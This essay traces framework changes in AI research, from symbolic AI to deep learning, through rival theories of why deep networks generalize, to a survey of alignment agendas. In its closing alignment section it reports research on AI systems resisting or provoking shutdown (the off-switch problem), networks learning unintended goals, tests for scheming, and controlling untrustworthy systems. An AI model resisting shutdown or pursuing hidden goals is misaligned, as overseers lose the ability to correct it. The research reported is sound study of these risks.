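The proof therefore applied to networks with a single layer of weights. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a teaching text, lists broader conclusions that many people drew from the book, including that neural networks in general could not learn complex patterns and were useless for vision. Papert (1988) agreed that readers had taken the book as proof that the approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less".

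There were better reasons to doubt neural networks in 1969, when nobody knew an efficient way to train a network with several layers and computers were slow. Funding also played a part. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that from 1964 to 1974 a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the AI funding from two of the main American military sources. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Olazaran holds that technical superiority can never explain why one side wins, because the two sides are arguing about which approach is superior. That seems too strong here, since the proofs were correct and the training problem was real, though neither justified giving up on networks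 with more layers.

Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, solved the training problem. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Cardon and colleagues note that other researchers had already formulated the method in 1970 and 1974. Like Mendel's paper, it was available for years before most of the people who needed it adopted it.

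### From expert systems to statistics

In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs like MYCIN that apply rules collected from specialists. People had to write every rule by hand, and the programs failed wherever a rule was missing. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule that only women get such diseases. The market collapsed at the end of the decade.

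Researchers at IBM had meanwhile built a speech recognition program with hardly any linguistic rules. It used a hidden Markov model, which estimates from a large body of text how likely each word is to follow another and uses those probabilities to choose between words that sound alike. By 1984 the program could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. It used machine learning but not a neural network. In the same decade Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which update linked beliefs as evidence comes in. Support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin, followed in the 1990s.

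Support vector machines had a theoretical advantage over neural networks. Training is a search for the weights that give the smallest error, and for a support vector machine this search is certain to succeed because the error has only one minimum. A neural network's error can have many minima, so the search may end at one that isn't the lowest. Reviewers often rejected neural network papers for this reason. Between 1995 and 2007, the few researchers who kept working on neural networks, led by Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, depended on a single Canadian research institute for support.

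### ImageNet 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by hand. Entrants in its 2012 contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, and then tested them on new ones. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 15.3 percent for their neural network, AlexNet, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. (A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered the figures as 17 and about 27.)

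The design differed mainly in size from LeNet, which LeCun built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call the two nearly identical.

| | LeNet (1989) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 | 8 |
| Adjustable parameters | 10,000 | 60 million |
| Labelled images | 9,298 | About 1.2 million |
| Hardware | Conventional processor | Graphics cards |

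Graphics cards, designed for video games, can do many calculations at once. By 2009 researchers had used them to train networks up to 70 times faster than before.

In 2011, it was easy to be wrong about why AI was progressing slowly. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) blamed philosophical rather than technical limitations and proposed a new scientific method. A year later, Krizhevsky and his colleagues made great progress in image recognition with an old method, more data and faster hardware.

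### Measuring the changes of lead

Cardon and colleagues used keywords to sort publications into a symbolic AI group of 65,522 and a neural network group of 106,278, and compared how often each group was cited from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks were cited more in the early years, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s.

The last date looks odd, because conferences were rejecting neural network papers at the time. The likely explanation is that the search terms didn't cover Bayesian networks or support vector machines. The citations show neural networks overtaking symbolic AI, but not whether neural networks led machine learning as a whole.

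In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of arXiv, an online archive, from 1993 to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, those connected with rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Most of the change from rules to machine learning had happened by the early 2000s, but neural networks pulled away from other kinds of machine learning only in the 2010s. The archive holds only a fraction of each year's research, but Koch and Peterson found the same late rise in 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues. Output on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed roughly level.

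### Did benchmarks make the difference?

Koch and Peterson credit the speed of this takeover largely to benchmarking, the practice of scoring every method on the same task and data. They describe AI before the late 1980s as a protoscience, in which rival schools gathered around strong personalities and had no agreed way to decide between their theories. DARPA, the American military research agency, gave the leading figures large grants with few conditions.

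After the disappointments of that period, DARPA began setting tasks, such as transcribing speech, and scoring each team's program by its accuracy on recordings the team had not seen. In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". The next year five more teams entered, and the hidden Markov model won easily.

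Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let researchers compare methods without first agreeing on what intelligence is, but also narrowed the field. Once a paper needed a record score to get published, the safest plan was to slightly improve the method that already held the record. After 2012 that method was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

The history supports only part of this thesis. Several methods coexisted through about 25 years of benchmarking, so benchmarks alone don't produce a single dominant method. Koch and Peterson attribute the delay to data and computing power being too scarce for any method to win by much, and to reviewers still caring about efficiency and theory. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that large datasets and graphics cards were the immediate cause of the takeover. Benchmarks also can't have started the turn to statistics,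 since IBM's system already worked three years before DARPA's first contest. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, credits Pearl's mathematics, rather than any contest, with persuading leading researchers to accept probability.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a shared test made a result hard to ignore. Neural networks were reading cheques commercially from 1996, but most AI researchers carried on with other methods. In 2012, computer vision experts entered the same contest as a neural network and lost to it by 11 points.

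The score showed which method worked better but not why, and deep learning theorists still disagree about the reason. Agreement on a method is also weak evidence that a field has matured, since researchers can agree that a method works without understanding why.

### What nobody had thought of

Deep learning's takeover in 2012 is one of the clearest cases of a known rival replacing the dominant approach. Neural networks had been in the literature for decades, and the main changes were in data, computing power and, to a lesser extent, measurement. A researcher listing the candidate methods in 2005 would have included neural networks but probably ranked them too low, much as geologists ranked continental drift too low in 1925.

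The case for an unconceived successor rests on developments after 2012. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to every other word. The leading earlier designs had processed text one word at a time. Developers then trained very large transformers to predict the next word in text from much of the internet. These pretrained models turned out to be capable of in-context learning, the ability to perform a new task after reading a few examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. In 2012, getting a network to do a new task normally meant training it on labelled examples of that task. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, regards the arrival of such models as arguably a new paradigm shift.

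Parts of this were familiar. IBM's group was already estimating the next word from large bodies of text in the 1970s. Burfoot's new method was to compress huge databases of text and images, and the better a program predicts what comes next in a text, the further it can compress it. So the list in 2012 included the goal of learning language by prediction, but it didn't include the transformer, and nobody seems to have expected in-context learning. Someone who bet on neural networks in 2012 would have been right, but would have had no idea that people would soon be giving these systems instructions in ordinary language, which was an important thing for an alignment researcher to miss.

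Kuhn's terms don't settle whether the pretrained models count as a separate change. Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a paradigm shifts when a field replaces the success stories that define what it is about. By that standard, AlexNet and the pretrained models each count as a paradigm shift. *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, however, argues that deep learning is not yet a full paradigm for computer vision. The disagreement may be over whether a paradigm has to explain its successes or only produce them.

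### Will deep learning be replaced?

Hao observed in 2019 that a different technique had led in each decade since the 1950s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. Hao's list contains five changes in about fifty years, or 0.1 per year. At that rate, deep learning had only about a 25 percent chance of still leading 14 years after 2012. It does still lead, which counts weakly against the pattern. Hao's own data also show that the pattern was less regular than it sounds, with several methods competing throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

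Deep learning may also keep its lead for reasons mostly unrelated to whether a better method exists. Researchers at large companies told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was a safe way to improve a model, whereas a search for a new method might find nothing. One of them, François Chollet, a developer of deep learning software, expected people to explore new directions once the current approach stopped producing progress. If he is right, the lack of a replacement so far is only weak evidence that nothing could replace deep learning.

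LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His proposed alternative is also a neural network, but it learns to predict how the world changes instead of predicting text. If he is right, the next change will be another replacement by a known rival, and it will happen within deep learning. Nobody can say whether a successor to deep learning as a whole would be a known rival, such as a hybrid of networks and symbolic rules, or something new.

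### Classifying the shifts

Each successor in the table is judged by what researchers knew at a date when the older approach was still well established. The table leaves out expert systems, which were a new kind of symbolic AI.

| Change | Date for judging | Broad approach | Worked-out method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neural models to symbolic AI | 1958 | Known rival | Known rival |
| Symbolic AI to statistical learning | 1975 | Known rival | Known rival (doubtful) |
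| Statistical learning to deep learning | 2005 | Known rival | Known rival |
| Earlier deep learning to pretrained transformers | 2012 | Not counted | Unconceived |

It is unclear whether statistical learning counts as a broad approach new since 1975, because hidden Markov models already existed then but Bayesian networks and support vector machines did not. Pretrained transformers don't count because they are still neural networks.

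AI therefore adds three successors among broad approaches and four among worked-out theories or methods. Heredity, geology and psychology supplied six of each. None of the nine broad successors was unconceived, so with a flat prior the estimated probability that a broad successor is unconceived falls from 0.13 to about 0.09. Five of the ten worked-out successors were unconceived, which lowers the estimate for that group from 0.63 to 0.50. That estimate would be 0.58 if statistical learning counted as unconceived, and 0.45 if pretrained transformers were left out as a continuation of deep learning.

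## Competing explanations of why deep networks generalize

Deep learning became the dominant approach in AI before anyone could explain why it works so well on data it wasn't trained on. Theorists have since proposed many explanations, and other theorists have weakened most of them, often within two or three years.

A network generalizes if it does well on both its training examples and new ones. To measure this, researchers hold back some data as a test set. If an image classifier makes no errors on its training images and gets 11 percent of the test images wrong, its generalization gap is 11 percentage points. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a small gap doesn't show whether the network will behave well in unfamiliar situations, which alignment researchers also need to know.

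### The classical bound

If a straight line passes close to ten data points, it has probably captured a real trend, because ten random points rarely lie near a line. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through almost any ten points, so its fit is very weak evidence of one. Classical theory generalizes this idea. The more patterns a class of models can fit, the greater its capacity, and the more data we need before a good fit is evidence of a real trend.

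The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theory guarantees with high probability that:

gap ≤ √(VC dimension / number of training examples)

With a VC dimension of 500 and 50,000 examples, the gap is at most about 10 points. But a deep network's VC dimension is often at least as large as its number of parameters, as *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) points out. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. If the VC dimension equals the number of parameters,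 the bound is √33, or about 5.7. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. The actual gap was about 11 points, and lowering the bound to that would take more than 130 million images.

### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested a possible defense of the classical theory, that a network never uses most of its capacity. They gave the training images random labels, so a picture of a cat might be labeled "ship". A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them. Inception still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but got 9.8 percent of the test images right, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it got 86 percent of the test images right. In another experiment, a larger Inception network fitted about a million random labels in 1,000 categories with 95 percent accuracy.

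Capacity is a property of the model class, and both CIFAR-10 runs used the same class. A capacity bound therefore gives the same guarantee for both runs, although the generalization gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the network would have failed to fit the random labels if its effective capacity had been small.

Zhang and colleagues also tested regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, for instance by penalizing large weights. The networks still generalized fairly well without it, and most could fit random labels even with it.

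The classical theorems are still true, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes their guarantees as too coarse for deep learning. The random-label experiments discredited only the claim that limited capacity explains the small gap between training and test error. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, so theorists now had to explain why training finds one that also works on new data.

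### Flat minima

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a network generalizes if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. We can specify the weights there with less precision, which leaves less room for memorized detail. One measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the largest rise in error within a fixed distance of the minimum.

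*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed how to change a minimum's sharpness without changing the network's behaviour. Take a tiny network whose output is w₂ × max(w₁x, 0), with both weights equal to 1. If we divide w₁ by 10 and multiply w₂ by 10, the output stays the same for every input. But adding 0.01 to w₁ now changes the output by 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The two networks generalize equally well, although one minimum is much sharper. Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make a minimum as sharp as we like by a standard measure.

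The proof rules out the simple claim that sharp minima generalize badly, but the flat minima that training finds in practice may still tend to generalize better than the sharp ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that they do, because flat solutions are easier to compress.

### Norms, margins and uniform convergence

Other theorists replaced the number of parameters with the size of the weights, which mathematicians measure with norms. They combined this with the margin, the amount by which the network's score for the correct label exceeds its score for the next best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a typical bound is:

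gap ≤ (B d √h / (γ √m)) × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × D

Here B is the maximum size of an input, d the number of layers, h their width, γ the margin and m the number of training examples. Each ‖W‖ is the most that one layer can stretch its input, and D measures how far the weights moved during training.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on five-layer networks that read handwritten digits. As the number of training examples, m, increased, the test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by more than 60 percent but made the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further during training. They did better when each training step used more examples.

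Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. It limits the gap between training and test error for every model in a set at once, so the limit also holds for whichever model training produces. A smaller set can give a tighter bound, so they used the smallest possible one, containing only models that gradient descent (the usual training method) would find. In three artificial examples, one of them a simple linear classifier, every model in this set had a test error of at most ε, but the best possible bound on the gap was still at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, each model gets at least 99 percent of new examples right, but the bound still allows a gap of 99 percentage points.

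This happens because the set contains models learned from other training data. For nearly any training set, one of those models is very accurate on new examples but gets almost all of that training set wrong. Gradient descent would not produce that model from that training set, but a uniform convergence bound must still hold for it.

The examples show that the method can fail, but they don't show that it must fail for the networks people use. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that later researchers made it work in similar cases, though only by analysing a substitute for the trained model or a restricted version of the problem. Still, after 2019 there was much less reason to expect that refining the norms again would explain why deep networks generalize.

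### Compression and PAC-Bayes

A family of bounds called PAC-Bayes, which dates from the 1990s, depends on which models we favour in advance rather than on how many there are. Wilson gives a simpler relative from the 1980s:

gap ≤ √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

P(h) is the weight we gave model h before seeing the data, n is the number of examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If we give more weight to models that compress to smaller files, log(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed file.

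The small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, which gives a useless bound of 19. If we could compress the trained network to, say, 8,000 bits, the bound would drop to about 0.24. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten categories needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, which puts the bound above 1. Compressed size therefore distinguishes learning from memorizing, which the VC dimension does not.

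Wilson reports that he and his colleagues used this approach to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter had objected that earlier bounds of this kind applied only to a compressed or otherwise altered copy of the network. Wilson replies that the newer bounds apply to networks trained in the normal way.

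*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that no bound calculated only from the training data and the trained model can be tight for every learning algorithm and every source of data. A bound that was tight only for photographs and text would still be valuable. A more serious limitation of compression bounds is that we have to train a network before we know how much it can be compressed. These bounds show that a compressible network will generalize, but they don't explain why training produces compressible networks.

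### The infinite-width limit

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues described a case that theorists could solve. With the usual scaling of the initial weights, the wider a network's layers are, the less each weight moves during training. In the limit of infinite width, a linear approximation describes the network throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ for the current ones, and the gradient ∇f gives the effect of each weight on the output. Training then amounts to kernel regression, an older method that predicts the answer for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity of x and x′ is ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), so theorists can calculate the expected test error instead of merely bounding it.

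This formula fixes the similarities before training starts, whereas real networks learn them. Wilson uses the example of predicting which way a face is turned. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have very different pixels, but a network learns to treat them as similar. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), fixing the similarities often makes the theory overestimate how much data a network needs.

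Theorists fixed this by dividing the network's output by its width instead of by the square root of the width. The weights then have to move further to produce the same output, and the network learns features even at infinite width. Engineers can use the resulting rules to tune the training step size on a small network and keep the same setting for a large one.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to teach that as a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, because the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall, which begins once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

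A linear model shows why this can happen. With 100 examples and 100 coefficients, usually only one solution fits exactly, and noise in the data can force its coefficients to extreme values. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit, and the usual methods choose the one with the smallest coefficients, which is often much less erratic. Wilson traces double descent to a 1989 paper and reproduces it in a linear model. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that later researchers found curves with any number of peaks. Double descent damaged the textbook account, but it doesn't explain why deep networks generalize and itself needs explaining.

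### Comparing the measures

Most explanations come with a complexity measure, a number that should be lower for networks that generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 such measures. They chose seven training settings, such as depth, width and the size of the training steps, and gave each three values. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and a second dataset, of house-number images, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because differences in that loss could by themselves have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy.

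They then ranked the networks by each measure and by their actual gap. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The last column of the table averages comparisons between networks that differ in only one setting, which makes an accidental match less likely.

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
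| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm (based on the weights along each route through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The bound based on spectral norms, the layer-stretching factors in the earlier formula, did worst. Networks that it rated as more complex usually generalized better. Sharpness did best, although Dinh and colleagues had shown two years earlier that it could be manipulated. The adjusted version of sharpness is also harder to manipulate, because a 1 percent change to a weight has the same effect in both of Dinh and colleagues' equivalent networks.

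*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) judged 24 measures by their worst case instead of their average. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of settings. A measure that fails this test can still be a useful guide, but it can't be the full explanation. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found that measures based on flatness and paths were again among the most reliable, so their advantage isn't limited to one set of photographs.

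### Two current positions

Wilson thinks older theory already explains the supposed mysteries. In his view, a model generalizes if it is flexible enough to fit almost anything but prefers simple solutions. He demonstrates this with a polynomial that includes powers of x up to 150, with a larger penalty on higher powers. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise, as Inception could. He concedes that networks are unusual in other ways, including how well they learn which examples are similar.

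Simon and his 13 co-authors argue that a new theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. They cite five lines of work:

1. Simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly.
2. Limits such as infinite width.
3. Simple empirical laws. The best known are scaling laws, in which test loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computing power.
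4. Theories of training settings, which predict how to adjust them as a network grows.
5. Regularities that appear across different designs and kinds of data.

The two sides disagree most about whether the details of training matter. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers chose weights at random until a set fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones. This suggests that most weights that fit the data generalize well, so the training method need not be sophisticated. But guessing is practical only for small problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about large networks. Simon and colleagues accept that networks probably tend toward simple solutions, and they want to know how training and the structure of the data produce that tendency.

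To make his case, Wilson would need to predict from a network's design and data how compressible it will be, before anyone trains it. Simon and colleagues set themselves a similar test. They want to calculate in advance the exponents in scaling laws, which give the rate of improvement. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, doubling the network's size cuts the loss by about 7 percent. Simon and colleagues admit that no theory can yet predict these exponents reliably in realistic settings. They would also need to say what kind of simplicity training favours, if there is a single kind.

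Other theorists are still proposing new foundations. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) offer a measure based on the features a network has learned, and claim bounds orders of magnitude tighter than several earlier kinds. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) proposes another framework.

### Classifying the changes

Theorists abandoned several explanations in these ten years but almost none of the findings. Networks still fit random labels, double descent still appears, larger networks still tend to generalize better, and scaling laws have become more useful. Any new explanation has to account for all of these findings.

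Only two of the changes had a clear successor.

| Change | Date for judging | Broad approach | Worked-out theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity to a preference for simple solutions | 2010 | Known rival | Known rival (doubtful) |
| Fixed-similarity limit to feature-learning limits | 2018 | Known rival | Unconceived (doubtful) |

Work on flat minima, PAC-Bayes and an early bound based on weight norms had been published by 2010, and the detailed bounds followed in 2017. By 2018 several groups had described a feature-learning limit for networks with one hidden layer, but the version for deeper networks came two or three years later. The table omits uniform convergence, which lost credibility without an agreed successor, and flat minima, which theorists revised rather than replaced.

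With these two cases added, we have 11 successors if we count broad approaches, none of them unconceived, and 12 if we count worked-out theories, six of them unconceived. With a flat prior, the estimated probability that a successor is unconceived falls from 0.09 to 0.08 for broad approaches and stays at 0.50 for worked-out theories. Reclassifying one doubtful entry would change the estimate for worked-out theories to 0.43 or 0.57.

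The yearly rate is much less certain. Two replacements in the ten years since 2016 give a rate of 0.2 per year, which implies an 86 percent chance of another within ten years. But starting the count with a replacement exaggerates the rate. Starting in 1998, when capacity theory was well established, gives 0.07 per year and a 51 percent chance. Also counting the damage to flat minima and uniform convergence would raise the rate since 2016 to 0.4. The infinite-width limit may never have led the field, since several explanations always had supporters.

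We also can't yet say whether the theorists' list was complete, because nobody knows which explanation is right. If Wilson is right, the main idea was published before deep learning became dominant, and most theorists underrated it. If Simon and colleagues are right, the theory is missing even from today's list, because nobody has finished working it out.

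## How often alignment has replaced its own frameworks

Alignment's record covers only about 25 years. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the field's history into three periods. Before 2000, a few writers speculated about machines smarter than people. From 2000 to about 2014, researchers reasoned about advanced AI as an ideal rational agent. Since then, most have studied neural networks. At least eight frameworks date from the last two periods.

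### Goals for an ideal agent

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expected the first AI that could improve itself to gain nearly absolute power over the physical world, so the future would depend on its goal. An ideal agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected value according to its goal. The task was therefore to specify a goal that is safe to maximise.

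Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), was that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes would agree. He meant it as a design philosophy rather than something to program, and left open how much agreement would be enough. Burden et al. question the picture of AI as a maximiser behind this work, since humans are the most general intelligence we know of and don't obviously maximise anything.

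The framework mostly produced essays and thought experiments about goals that turn out badly when a powerful agent pursues them literally. It has nearly disappeared. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), from an annual series of surveys, lists a project in which fewer than ten people were still trying to write a fully formal goal.

MIRI's researchers also studied the ideal agent mathematically, aiming to define terms such as "agent" precisely enough to prove things about any advanced AI, whatever its design. One of their results concerns an AI with an off switch. If the AI values being switched off too little, it will resist, and if it values it too much, it will behave badly so that people switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues showed that making the AI value being switched off and staying on equally doesn't work either, because it then has a reason to take large risks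 and force a shutdown whenever they don't pay off.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and communication, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough. That year's survey put "MIRI Agent Foundations" in its "graveyard" of inactive agendas. Nobody had refuted the framework, though, and some of the researchers continued the work elsewhere. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, lists agent foundations as an active agenda with ten papers and posts.

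### Learning what people want

If nobody can write down a safe goal, perhaps an AI can learn one by watching people. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley described this as a game for two players, a human and a robot, and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because the human and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it, for example by performing a task in an unusual way to show which part matters to her.

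Uncertainty about θ gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot asks first and the user always judges correctly, the expected value is 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would hurt her.

The result depends on her judgement. If she is wrong 40 percent of the time, asking is worth (0.6 × 0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.4 × 10), which is also 2, so the robot gains nothing by asking. Researchers at MIRI also objected that a robot that has finished learning is no longer uncertain, so it has no reason to defer. This is a serious problem if the robot becomes confident of the wrong θ.

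Researchers still develop such models, under the name "assistance games", but the 2025 survey lists only five outputs. Companies adopted a simpler method that Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017:

1. People compare pairs of outputs from a model and pick the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that people prefer A to B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance.
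3. Further training adjusts the original model to produce outputs with higher scores.

In 2022 OpenAI used this method to train language models to follow instructions. Later that year Anthropic published a variant, constitutional AI, in which a model makes some of the comparisons using a written list of principles.

Training on feedback assumes an AI much like today's language models. Arb Research lists further assumptions that would make it a sufficient answer, including that progress is smooth, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training doesn't give them goals of their own. The surveyors reconstructed this theory themselves, and *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 survey, says they had not seen any of the companies state it. The method is nevertheless the industry standard. The 2023 and 2024 surveys estimated that about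 a thousand people worked on it full-time, and the 2025 survey estimated more than 500, but these estimates are too rough to show a decline.

### Supervising work that people can't check

Feedback stops working when people can't tell good outputs from bad ones. Christiano proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and AI assistants answer those. A new model learns to imitate the person and assistants together, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

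In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The proposal assumes that it's easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. The three researchers tested the idea with a simple program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two competing AIs chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The experiment is weak evidence about arguments made in words, because the AIs could only reveal real pixels, while a debater using words can also lie.

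According to the 2023 survey, the large companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on this kind of supervision. In the 2025 survey, amplification no longer had its own entry and debate had six outputs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 people work full-time on a related idea, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. OpenAI created a Superalignment team to automate alignment research, but dissolved it in 2024. Readers of that year's survey disagreed about whether anything beyond the team's name had disappeared, and one of the compilers replied that other groups were continuing the agenda. Arb Research reports that OpenAI now has no public alignment agenda.

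### Goals that nobody chose

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that even a perfect training goal might not be enough, because training could produce a network that pursues a different goal. The two goals might lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Burden et al. call this the inner alignment problem and distinguish it from the outer problem of choosing what to train for.

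In a simple demonstration in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. They had rewarded it for getting the coin, but it had learned to go right. Researchers in this framework now build models with deliberate flaws and test ordinary models for hidden aims.

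Since about 2023, another group has assumed that a capable AI may be untrustworthy and has looked for ways to get useful work from it while limiting the harm it can do.

### Where the frameworks stand

The last column of the table uses the 2025 survey, which covers the year to 30 November 2025.

| Framework | Start | Kind of AI it assumed | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying a goal for an ideal agent | 2000 | A perfect maximiser | Almost inactive |
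| Mathematics of idealized agents | About 2010 | A perfect maximiser that can reason about itself | Small, 10 outputs |
| Learning values from behaviour | 2016 | An assistant unsure of its user's wishes | Small, 5 outputs |
| Training on feedback or written principles | 2017 | Neural networks as companies train them | Industry standard, 16 outputs on methods used after initial training |
| Amplification and debate | 2018 | Systems better than their supervisors | Small, 6 outputs on debate |
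| Learned goals | 2019 | A network that may have acquired its own goal | Active under several headings, 7 outputs on tests for scheming |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 2020 | Any trained network | Large, 33 outputs, plus 44 on one method |
| Limiting harm from untrustworthy systems | 2023 | A capable system that may work against its users | Growing, 22 outputs |

These counts are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own entry, found that the survey's titles for the company's three outputs were invented, though the links were correct. Counting papers also misses work that companies don't publish, which is probably why training on feedback looks so small.

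*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a similar picture of which frameworks are prominent. Navaie planned a representative sample of alignment papers and divided the field into training on human feedback, safety testing, reverse-engineering and robustness, with no separate category for any of the older theoretical frameworks.

### From circuits to sparse autoencoders

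Interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained model works, has changed direction more visibly than any other part of alignment. It had rival schools before alignment researchers took it up. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe one school that explains only models designed to be explainable and another that tries to explain ordinary models after training. They think neither has achieved much, partly because convincing explanations often do not match what the model does.

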